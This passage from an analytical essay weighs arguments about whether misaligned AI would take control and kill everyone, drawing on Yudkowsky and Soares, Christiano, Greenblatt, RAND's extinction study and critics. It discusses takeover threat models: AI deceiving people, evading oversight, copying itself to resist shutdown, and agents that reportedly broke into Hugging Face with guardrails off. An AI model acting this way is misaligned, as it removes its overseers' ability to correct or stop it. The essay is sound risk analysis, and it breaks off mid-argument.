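Step 3 is less secure. Evolution shows that a selection process can produce wants that differ from what it selected for. But developers, unlike evolution, can test a model and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how a machine will behave once it has far more options. A model that acts nicely 95% of the time need not be 95% nice, because many different motives would produce the same conduct in training. This is a good reason to distrust the tests, but it leaves the machine's real aims unknown, and step 3 requires them to differ enough from ours to cause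 a conflict.

Step 4 depends on how suddenly AI systems become powerful. If a system jumps from being easy to contain to being impossible to resist, people will have no chance to practise. If progress is gradual, misaligned systems might spend years too weak to win a fight, and would do better by cooperating with people and with one another. Developers would also catch some of them misbehaving, which would give people more chances to stop in time. But a system that cooperates only because it is weak could stop cooperating once it is strong.

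A machine might also take control without being superintelligent. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) define a "prepotent" AI as one that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and that people could not stop even if they all agreed to try. They describe three abilities that might be enough: outdoing all the world's scientists and engineers combined, multiplying and consuming resources too fast for people to intervene, and manipulating nations into ceding control. They point out that a virus can kill a large animal without being smarter than the animal, because it only has to get past the immune system.

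The claim about control is best supported as a conditional. Christiano, who disputes much of the second half of the argument, still expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. It is much less certain that they will build it that way, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. In 2023, Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at only about 20%.

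### Why an indifferent machine would not leave people alone

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a superintelligence that had taken control and was indifferent to people would kill them for their resources and to protect itself.

Soares starts with the energy stored in living things. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, burning the whole biosphere would give the machine a one-time gain equal to about ten days of the Earth's sunlight, which is a weak reason to kill everyone. His argument about the Sun is stronger. A machine maximising its energy supply could surround the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere), and the Earth would freeze in their shade. Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that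 removing them would be easier for the machine than guarding against a rival.

In the discussion under Soares's post, the researcher Carl Shulman disputes the last point. He thinks the machine could assign several superintelligent guards to every living person using little energy compared with what people's bodies use. If he is right, the risk of a rival would give a secure machine little reason to kill anyone, though it could still matter to a machine that had only just won.

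Another common reply is that space is so large that a superintelligence would have no need of the Earth. Yudkowsky answers this in an essay on whether such machines would leave the Earth a little sunlight. The Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky as seen from the Sun, so a machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that share of the sunlight by leaving a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, then worth $170 billion, for $77, which is about the same share of his fortune. He argues that a superintelligence could easily spare the sunlight but wouldn't necessarily do so, just as Arnault wouldn't necessarily give you the $77.

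Some readers objected that billions of people could ask Arnault for money, while there is only one Earth to save. But the machine would have countless other uses for the energy, and without some concern for people it would have no reason to put the Earth first. Yudkowsky also notes that a machine that did care wouldn't need a large solar system to keep people alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

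Ruling out milder outcomes still assumes that the AI wants a great deal of energy. Yudkowsky's simplest defence of this assumption is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Even an AI that wanted to minimise its own effort might do so by building a hard-working AI to serve it.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are far too confident that everyone would die. But in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* he agrees with them about machines that are totally indifferent to people. If such machines held all the power and nobody gave them a reason to keep people alive, he expects their industry would kill everyone, perhaps by boiling the oceans. The outcome in which machines ignore us is therefore the easiest of the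 four to rule out.

### The human fragility argument

Critch and Krueger reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the machine pursues goals. They point out that people need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, air free of poisons, and narrow ranges of temperature, pressure and radiation, whereas machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Most possible future states of the Earth would therefore kill people, and a prepotent AI would by definition change the Earth on a global scale. Unless someone tries to make it safe, it will probably bring about one of these deadly states.

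The argument is weak where it moves from "people could not survive in most possible states of the Earth" to "the machine will probably leave the Earth in a state people cannot survive". That probability depends on how likely each state is, as well as on how many of the states are unsurvivable. It is close to 1 if every possible state is equally likely, but it can be close to 0 if the machine is much more likely to produce one of the few states that people can survive. For example, most ways of arranging the materials in a house would be heaps of rubble, but a builder who renovates the house is unlikely to leave one.

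Critch and Krueger apply the argument to an "arbitrarily generated" AI, which they compare to an arbitrarily generated planet. They acknowledge that the real risk depends on the distribution the AI comes from, which depends in turn on how much effort people put into safety, and they decline to estimate that risk.

Survivable states are more likely than a simple count suggests, because developers don't pick an AI at random. Any real system will start from the Earth as it is, learn largely from human writing, and come from a company whose staff would die along with everyone else. But survivable states become less likely over time. If the machine keeps changing the Earth in one direction, for example by adding heat, the planet will eventually become uninhabitable for people unless something makes the machine stop.

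The number of things people need also matters less than it seems to, because a machine that kept the air breathable for our sake would presumably look after the water too. Suppose human life depends on 20 conditions, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But if all 20 conditions depend on a single fact, such as whether the machine has any reason to protect people, the chance could be as low as 10%.

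The fragility argument therefore supports step 5 but not step 7, because it is about cases where nothing in the process favours people. Even an uninhabitable Earth wouldn't guarantee extinction. People already use machines to stay alive when they visit deadly places, and some could survive in shelters if the AI were willing to maintain them.

### Whether people would have anything to offer

People who hope that a superintelligence would trade with us often cite David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Working alone, Freedonia takes 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania takes 50. With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot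 dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each still ends up with 30 of both, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

Ricardo's law compares trading with leaving the other side alone, so it doesn't show that trading is more profitable than killing the other side and taking its land. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work often no longer paid for their hay, and their numbers fell dramatically. A superintelligence would consider whether people could use their share of sunlight and matter to produce more of what it valued than it could produce with that share itself. Yudkowsky thinks it would be strange if they could. Soares adds that a capable enough machine would take people apart once it could build better trading partners from the pieces.

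This is a strong argument against expecting to sell our labour to a machine that is already far ahead and has nothing to fear from us. It is weaker for the period before the machine gets that far ahead. European colonists took land from Native Americans, but they also traded with them extensively. Trade can last while the weaker side has skills the stronger one lacks, or can inflict serious losses in a fight. People might strike a deal with an AI during that period, but they would need some way to make it honour the deal after they had lost their leverage.

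An AI might also spare us because someone else would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt suggests that it could meet aliens who care about humans and would offer such a reward. He also considers "acausal" trade, in which parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. Soares grants that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but says this isn't what people have in mind when they ask why it would kill us. These ideas are too speculative to justify much confidence that people would survive, but they make it harder to claim that extinction is certain.

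### How little concern would be enough

The most serious challenge to step 7 is that an AI would give up very little by keeping people alive. In a comment under Soares's post, Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. Sparing us would mainly delay the AI, probably by about a month, while it expanded its industry in a way that kept the Earth habitable. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would spend far more than that on goals they barely care about, such as respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

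Christiano therefore puts the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at about 50%, rather than 99%. Humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, care somewhat about creatures too weak to bargain with them. That concern evolved without anyone aiming for it, whereas developers train AI systems to imitate people and to seem kind. He also expects an AI's preferences to be a jumble, like ours, which would give it many ways to end up with a little concern for people.

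Yudkowsky thinks humans became kind through a series of accidents, including our ancestors' need to trade favours and their use of empathy to understand one another, and that training an AI would not repeat them. Christiano replies that a long list of separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, since other minds could become kind through different causes. His reply weakens the case that an AI has almost no chance of being kind, but a single species is very little evidence that the chance is high.

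Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the AI would have to care about us in exactly the right way. They imagine an AI that wants free people to get what they want, so it grants every wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. Other AIs they imagine enforce the values of the 2020s forever, steer human development towards their own odd tastes, or count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms. An AI that liked having people around might also want to alter them, as many conservationists would happily remove parasites from nature. Christiano objects that someone trying to help usually notices when the other party regards the help as no better than murder, and tries something else.

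Most of these examples show how slight concern for people could fail to produce a good future, and in several of them people are still alive. It takes much less understanding to avoid killing someone than to help them flourish. The examples therefore do more to rule out a free and happy humanity than a surviving one, but the word "everyone" in the title requires ruling out survival.

Soares has conceded some of this. In a comment on his own post, he wrote that he was not arguing with high confidence against a small future for humanity, perhaps in an alien zoo or on an asteroid converted into a computer. In another exchange with Christiano, he moved somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI would warp the people alive at the time rather than kill them.

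Needing few resources to survive does not protect humans if the AI systems are fighting each other. A month's delay makes almost no difference over the life of the universe, but a few days could decide a war. Christiano considers such a war the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover. He also thinks relatively weak systems might kill many people to win, for instance by carrying out threats.

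### How many people would die

Greenblatt puts numbers on these considerations, though he calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He gives an 85% chance that AI systems in control would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either their own or one supplied by someone else. He gives about a 20% chance that a slight motive would fail to save people, because the AI might be too impatient to accept the delay, might be in an industrial race with others, or might never get round to something it cares so little about. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a roughly 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough to save people.

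After allowing for stronger motives and for AI systems that don't want rapid growth, he estimates a 15% chance of extinction through industrial expansion. He adds about 4% for systems that actively want people dead or altered beyond recognition, and about 5% for killing during the takeover itself. He rounds the total to a 25% chance of extinction if misaligned AI takes over. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the overall expected toll is about half of everyone now alive, or roughly four billion people.

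The answer depends heavily on the first figure. A reader who replied to Greenblatt shared many of his intuitions but could not put the chance of even slight concern above 10–15%. If we replace 85% with 15% and change nothing else in that step, the chance that slight concern saves people falls from about 68% to 12%. Nobody has evidence that would settle whether 85% or 15% is closer to the truth. Greenblatt has also lowered his own estimate of the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, from 50% in a comment under Soares's post to about 20% later.

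Survival in his sense could also be grim. He would count people living in a shelter on a ruined planet as survivors, and also people who had agreed to become computer simulations. But he counts someone as dead if the AI rewires their brain without their consent so thoroughly that they become a very different person.

Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about these figures shouldn't change what most people do, because humanity would lose power over its future either way. Shulman thinks the disagreements matter a great deal for honesty. Most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so a false claim of near-certain death could frighten them into supporting a cause for the wrong reason. He compares this to climate activists claiming that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denies misleading anyone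 and says that nearly all the futures he finds plausible involve something he would call death. But the title doesn't mention the zoo or the asteroid, so a reader who takes it literally will be more certain than Soares has claimed to be.

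## The view that extinction can be set aside but lesser catastrophes cannot

Some researchers think AI could help to kill millions or even billions of people but would find it extremely hard to kill the last of them. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, made the most direct attempt to check this. He and his colleagues published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025, and he summarised it for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

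Marcus (2026) makes a narrower claim in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He tells people alarmed by Jacob Coxon's television interview that they needn't worry about extinction by 2030, though he thinks AI carries many real risks. Ruling out extinction within a few years is much easier than ruling it out altogether, and Vermeer's team was trying to do something closer to the latter.

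### Three routes to extinction

The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to refute this hypothesis. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction and left aside whether it would try.

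Because of the word "conclusively," a doubtful scenario could not refute the hypothesis, so the hypothesis could stand even if extinction were fairly likely. The design is suited to testing the claim that AI would certainly be able to kill everyone, but it can't show that the chance of extinction is small.

The first route was nuclear war. An AI might cause one if a government gave it a part in launch decisions, if it deceived the officials who make those decisions, or if it broke into the systems involved. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), RAND judged that strict safeguards make all of this impossible "at present", but that integrating AI into the decision chain could change that. Heidy Khlaaf told Scripps News that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear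 facilities, had to enter on a USB drive. Stuxnet also shows that isolation can fail, since an attacker needs only one person to carry in the drive.

The team excludes extinction by nuclear war mainly because they expect that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, rather than because of safeguards. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, also denies that nuclear war is an existential risk, although he calls both its likelihood and its consequences highly uncertain. Many people assume the opposite, and the Scripps News article describes nuclear weapons as generally understood to be capable of ending all human life.

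The team took engineered pathogens more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000, it would have to kill all but one person in two million. The team thought that engineered pathogens could probably be made almost always fatal, but that some communities would isolate themselves. An AI would then have to find and kill them while the power stations and data centres it ran on were losing their staff. Eric Xing points to an earlier obstacle. He told Scripps News that blueprints for chemical weapons are openly available, but few people have the weapons because laws and police control the supply chains.

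RAND's team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk and could not rule that risk out, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

The study's result on climate change was worse than most accounts of it suggest. Ordinary warming would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. But factories can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, which stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. Someone would have to produce them on an enormous scale without international monitors noticing. Of the routes studied, this one could most clearly kill everyone, but it is also the one where AI's role is least obvious. The report calls it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that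 it is unclear how AI would be instrumental.

The team also recognised that an attacker could combine methods, and that survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. Suppose three disasters in a row each killed 99.9% of the people still alive. The first would leave about 8 million survivors, and all three would leave about eight people if each killed at random. The real number would be much higher, because a remote community that escaped the first disaster would be more likely to escape the others. Even so, showing that no single method would cause extinction does not rule out a combination of them.

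### What an AI would need

Vermeer's team identified four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and don't discover the plan
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it have died

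They concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

The first requirement conflicts with Yudkowsky and Soares's account, in which the machine never aims at extinction and people die as a side effect of its industry. Vermeer says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That is convincing for the three they chose, but none of those involved a machine economy that overheated the planet. The fourth requirement applies to both accounts, since machines would need to run such an economy without human labour.

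An AI might need less than this to take control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what they would have to do much better first: plan on their own over long periods, hide their actions, evade oversight, gain access to real-world systems and resist being shut down. RAND's list also includes deception and access to physical systems, but it adds a wish to kill everyone and independence from human workers. If both lists are right, an AI could take power while it still needed people to keep it running.

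The hardest obstacles RAND found also come late. With both nuclear war and pathogens, the main difficulty is killing the last scattered survivors, and by then billions could already be dead. The study is therefore much less reassuring about catastrophe than about extinction. Protection against catastrophe has to come from earlier obstacles, such as safeguards on launching weapons and controls on dangerous materials. Consistent with this, Vermeer wants fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety. He opposes halting AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits.

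### How the finding changed in the retelling

In 2025 Vermeer wrote that extinction by AI would be "very hard" to bring about and that it was "not absurd" to think it could happen. By 2026 he was more critical of people who predict extinction. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes him as saying that such predictions pass for quantitative forecasts by qualified people but are "better understood as prophecies", because they all depend on critical assumptions that nobody can test.

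The same column reports that Vermeer's team said extinction threats could not be ruled out, then adds that the team thought they probably should be ruled out. The addition is the columnist's interpretation, and it is hard to reconcile with a report that called one of its three scenarios a true extinction threat. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* lists climate change among the unlikely routes to extinction, which is right for ordinary warming but leaves out the more potent greenhouse gases. The Sociable describes the study as wargames and simulations, as though the team had run the disasters and watched what happened, but they analysed scenarios.

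Vermeer is right that forecasts of extinction depend on untestable assumptions, but so does his own conclusion that killing everyone would be very hard. He has to assume that an AI would use something like the weapons people already know about, and that people would notice in time for some to hide.

### Chances to intervene

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues argued that an AI could not drive humans extinct without first passing many points at which people could stop it. They accept that AI could be involved in millions of deaths, for example through a flawed system connected to nuclear weapons. They also accept that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible, but consider it extremely unlikely.

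The researchers start with the ways one species has driven another extinct: competing for the same resources, hunting, and changing the environment. AI doesn't compete with us for resources at present, because people supply everything it uses. They mine its metals, build its chip factories and power stations, and lay its cables. The researchers expect that a superintelligence would see this and preserve humanity, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. It could do without us only if machines ran the whole supply chain. That is a long way off, because robotics advances much more slowly than software. Each major step towards it would also give people a chance to reconsider.

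An AI can't physically hunt people either, unless somebody gives it control of weapons of mass destruction, and governments can refuse to build such systems. People also decide how many data centres to build and how to power them. If an AI tried to manipulate people into doing these things, the researchers would rely on training and software like those that already protect people from email fraud.

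The need for human labour is a good reason to doubt that an AI would suddenly exterminate everyone, but a much weaker reason to expect people to stay in charge. An AI could rule the people it depended on, as kings ruled the peasants who fed them.

The researchers also weaken their case with an example from the Late Devonian, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction. About three-quarters of species disappeared, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. The researchers use this to show that the more intelligent species does not always win. But the plants did not intend any harm, so the example also supports Critch and Krueger's fear that something indifferent to people could destroy them by changing the Earth.

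Richards and colleagues compare giving priority to extinction with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell makes it rational to believe in God. The comparison is fair only if the chance of extinction is tiny. Someone who puts it at 10% is not making Pascal's wager, so Richards and colleagues' argument depends on how well the checkpoints would work.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the checkpoint argument as premises and a conclusion to assess each part. The premises are that a threatening superintelligence would have to pass several distinct checkpoints, and that people could intervene at any of them. The conclusion is that people can prevent the disaster. The checkpoints are whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole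 economy, whether to let it have weapons of mass destruction, and whether to switch it off.

Swoboda and colleagues find all but the first unpromising, because each would come after a superintelligence existed. Such a system could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, and break into networks. It could also copy itself to many places, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, once suggested that if an AI tried to exterminate people, they would notice and turn off the computers. Swoboda and colleagues think a superintelligence would have prepared for that.

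They are persuasive about the off switch but dismiss the need for physical resources too quickly. Money and stolen passwords would not give an AI a chip factory that runs without people. It would have to keep human workers cooperating for years, which would give them more opportunities to discover what it was doing. An AI that hid its aims well or paid good wages might still get through this period.

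Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence looks better, but it works only if people recognise the danger and agree to stop. Models have developed abilities their makers did not predict, and methods for explaining how a model works can give plausible but false answers. Competing companies also have a reason to play down what they find. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined. Anthropic's delay of its next model shows that a company will sometimes stop, but that is far less than every developer stopping for as long as necessary.

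The conclusion is also too weak to justify setting extinction aside, because people can be able to prevent something and still fail to do it. The argument needs to show that they probably would intervene, and the number of opportunities alone can't establish that.

### Human failings

The Los Angeles Times column gives a different reason to worry less about machines, which is that everything an AI does comes down to human activity. According to the column, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face because OpenAI had deliberately switched off the guardrails that would have stopped them. In other cases, managers left systems to run unattended. On this view, people can control AI if they make the effort.

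Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. In their version, AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human limitations, such as carelessness in designing a system, recklessness in using it or partisanship in regulating it. Reducing those limitations would therefore reduce the risk. We already have good reasons to reduce them, so there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeovers.

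They object mainly to the last step. People may need to study takeovers to learn which failings would be most dangerous, just as an engineer who wants to prevent careless mistakes at a dam has to know how dams burst.

They also doubt that human failings are always necessary. Several research groups could each act sensibly and publish separate results that become dangerous in combination. A defender could reply that failing to coordinate is itself a human failing. But if every harm from technology counts as a human failing, the first premise is trivially true and gives no guidance.

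Finally, people may be unable to overcome their limitations well enough or soon enough. Eminent experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the risk that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that humanity can reliably identify the danger, let alone manage it.

The column may well be right about who was to blame for the Hugging Face attack. But if a future system could resist correction, tracing its behaviour back to a careless manager would not restore control over it.

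### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a broader reason to expect that people will stay in control. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on how people and institutions adopt it, not that it is unimportant.

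Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would leave time to find and correct problems. Researchers first invent a method, then companies turn it into products, and then organisations have to change how they work before they benefit. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners redesigned them around electric motors. Where mistakes can kill, as in medicine, caution and regulation slow adoption further.

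They also separate intelligence from power. A system's power to change the world depends partly on what people allow it to do. They expect companies to limit that power with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs. As machines do more of the work, more human jobs would consist of supervising them. Their answer to the paperclip maximiser is that nobody would put a system in charge of anything important until it had proved reliable in less important work.

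They still recognize several risks: accidents, arms races, deliberate misuse, misalignment, and slower harms such as growing inequality and concentration of power. They regard a catastrophe caused by misalignment as the most speculative of these. They would rather make societies more resilient, so that an attack or accident does less damage, than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption is strongest for hospitals, banks and government offices, which choose whether to use a product. It is weaker for a system that gets into places where nobody has chosen to use it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. It is also weaker inside AI companies, which can use a new model to help build the next one without waiting for the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the Hugging Face attack was a failure of ordinary safeguards,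 which better engineering can fix, but they would be assuming that failures will stay small enough to learn from.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI do not come from any tested model or method, and that policies based on them could be costly and restrict people's freedom. They republished the essay, which dates from 2024, because talk of P(doom) was influencing policy more than ever, and they say the estimates have become no more rigorous since then. They argue that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence, and that governments should ask the same of anyone who gives a probability of extinction by AI. Narayanan does not object to forecasting in general, since he advises a panel of AI forecasters.

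They add that a safety movement centred on superintelligence works against a broader idea of safety, and call for a "big tent" instead. But their criticism counts against low estimates as much as high ones, so their case that the danger is small has to rest on the earlier argument about slow adoption and human control.

### Whether failing to find a route shows that none exists

Failing to find a way for AI to kill everyone is stronger evidence that none exists if the search was likely to find one. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a workable way exists. If analysts had a 90% chance of finding any way that existed, their failure would lower that probability to about 9%. If they had a 10% chance, it would fall only to about 47%.

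People rely on failed searches when they trust a cipher that many skilled attackers have spent years trying to break. Vermeer's search was much smaller, with three people examining three routes, and its finding about greenhouse gases means it did not entirely fail. The analysts are also less likely to think of every route an AI would consider if it plans better than they do. The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, objects that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would use only the three routes they had studied.

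A reader replied that any AI would still have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of another strategy. The request is fair, since an unspecified route to extinction is no evidence that extinction is likely. But as long as an unlisted route is possible, checking a list of routes cannot rule out extinction.

Extinction can be ruled out more firmly when the reason is a physical limit. However clever an AI is, it can do only so much damage with the 12,000 warheads that exist. To exceed that limit, it would have to make more weapons or invent better ones, as Soares expects it to do. That would take materials, factories and time, and people might notice. RAND's finding on nuclear war is therefore strong for an AI limited to existing weapons, but becomes weaker the longer the AI has to build new ones.

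Human adaptability has limits. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but can't be ruled out, partly because Earth has been through cataclysms that might wipe out humans if they happened now.

The Observatory's more important objection is that an AI would not have to kill everyone to win. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died and a country of 9 million surrendered. The comparison makes conquest look too easy, because a German army had already invaded and the Dutch could expect most of their people to survive a surrender. People who thought surrender meant extermination would have much more reason to keep fighting. But an AI that wanted control could conceal its plans, or might have no plans to kill anyone at the time.

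Once an AI had permanent control, the difficulty of killing everyone quickly would no longer matter. It could take centuries, and nobody could hide from it or shut down its factories. The obstacles RAND describes protect people who are still in control. After a takeover, their survival would depend on whether the AI had any reason to keep them alive. Vermeer's team left this out because they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone.

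## How excluding one outcome changes the probability of the others

The probabilities of all possible outcomes have to add up to 100%, so anyone who rules out extinction has to move the probability they gave it to other outcomes. Where it should go depends on the reason for ruling extinction out.

Suppose someone thinks that this century there is an 80% chance of no catastrophe, a 12% chance of a recoverable catastrophe, a 5% chance that people permanently lose control but survive, and a 3% chance of extinction. These figures are invented for illustration. Each possible future counts once, under its worst outcome, so a plague followed by permanent machine rule counts as loss of control. The three bad outcomes total 20%.

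### Three ways to rule out extinction

The table shows how the probabilities change if the person learns only that extinction won't happen, learns that some people would survive any disaster, or learns that AI will never become capable enough to overpower humanity.

| Outcome | At the start | Extinction won't happen, no reason given | Some people always survive | AI never becomes capable enough |
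|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 80% | 82.5% | 80% | 92% |
| Recoverable catastrophe | 12% | 12.4% | 12–15% | 8% |
| Permanent loss of control | 5% | 5.2% | 5–8% | 0% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All bad outcomes (rounded) | 20% | 17.5% | 20% | 8% |

If a survey question asks people to assume that humanity survives, without giving a reason, the right method is to divide the probability of each remaining outcome by 0.97. Those outcomes had a combined probability of 97%, so this brings the total back to 100%. The total probability of a bad outcome falls from 20% to about 17.5%, because most of extinction's share goes to the futures without a catastrophe. Few real arguments work this way, because they give a reason for ruling out extinction, and that reason is also information about the other outcomes.

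Suppose extinction is ruled out because some people will always escape to remote places. An AI could still break free and release a plague that kills billions, but the plague wouldn't kill everyone. The 3% therefore moves to the lesser disasters, and the total stays at 20%. If the survivors rebuild and govern themselves, a recoverable catastrophe becomes more likely. If machines rule them, the probability of permanent loss of control rises from 5% to 8%. RAND's point about scattered survivors makes extinction less likely without making a takeover less likely. The same is true of Paul Christiano's argument that an AI might spare people because doing so would take so little of its resources.

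If AI never becomes capable enough to overpower humanity, that also rules out a takeover and many of the lesser disasters, because they share a cause with extinction. How far the chance of a catastrophe falls depends on how many of them need capable AI. The table assumes that AI has a 50% chance of becoming that capable, and that extinction, loss of control and 8 of the 12 percentage points of recoverable catastrophe require AI that capable. The other 4 points come from people misusing weaker systems in the 50% of futures where AI stays weak. If we learn that we are in one of those futures, the chance of a catastrophe is 4 in 50, or 8%.

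Evidence that makes a shared cause less likely, without ruling it out, also lowers these risks together. If the chance of sufficiently capable AI falls from 50% to 25%, the risk of extinction falls from 3% to 1.5%, loss of control from 5% to 2.5%, and recoverable catastrophe from 12% to 10%.

Conditional probability gives all three answers. Dividing by 0.97 is correct only when the new information is equally likely under every remaining outcome. Evidence that AI will stay weak doesn't meet this condition, because it is far more likely in futures without a catastrophe than in futures where machines take over.

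Some arguments hold that AI would fail at an early step on one route to catastrophe. Eric Xing doubts that an AI could turn the design of a lethal virus into a working one. If he is right, a plague that kills a billion people and one that kills everyone both become less likely, but the risk from other weapons stays the same. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking an essential step reduces the risk on that path, but that estimating the total risk also requires checking for other routes and shared weaknesses. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that P(doom) depends on how the layers of protection relate to one another, which matters whenever someone multiplies the probabilities of a scenario's stages.

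### Ruling out the milder outcomes

Yudkowsky and Soares reason in the other direction, from ruling out milder outcomes to the likelihood of extinction. In the invented example, suppose we learn only that there will be no recoverable catastrophe and no loss of control with survivors. That leaves extinction at 3% and no catastrophe at 80%. Dividing by their total of 0.83 raises extinction to only about 3.6%, because nearly all the probability of the excluded outcomes goes to no catastrophe.

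The probability of extinction rises more if the reason for excluding an outcome is that a machine in control would never leave anyone alive. The 5% assigned to loss of control then moves to extinction, bringing it to 8%. If every lesser catastrophe also grew until it killed everyone, the probability of extinction would reach 20%. No argument about how disasters end could raise it further, because the remaining 80% is the probability that no disaster happens.

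Anyone arguing that extinction is the most likely outcome has to dispute the 80% by showing that a disaster will probably begin. Yudkowsky and Soares's case for this depends on the claims that a superintelligence would have aims that conflict with ours and that it would win. Their arguments about sunlight, trade and slight concern for people apply only after the machine has won, so someone could accept all of them and still think extinction unlikely.

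*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, also makes a conditional claim. If we learn that AI will become capable enough to overpower humanity, the probability of extinction in the example doubles to 6%, loss of control doubles to 10%, and recoverable catastrophe rises to 16%. Even if every loss of control ended in extinction, the probability of extinction would be 16%, well short of the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares claim. They would reply that the starting figures are much too low for a world with superintelligence. They may be right, but they need to argue for that directly, because excluding the alternatives to extinction doesn't show it.

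People can also mislead by dropping a condition. In the example, if some disaster happens, the chance that it is extinction is 3 in 20, or 15%. Quoting 15% as the overall chance of extinction would give a figure five times the person's actual estimate.

### When the argument might be wrong

So far the example has treated each exclusion as certain, but an argument for ruling something out can contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for this while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They pointed out that when a report gives the probability of a disaster, it gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability we want is:

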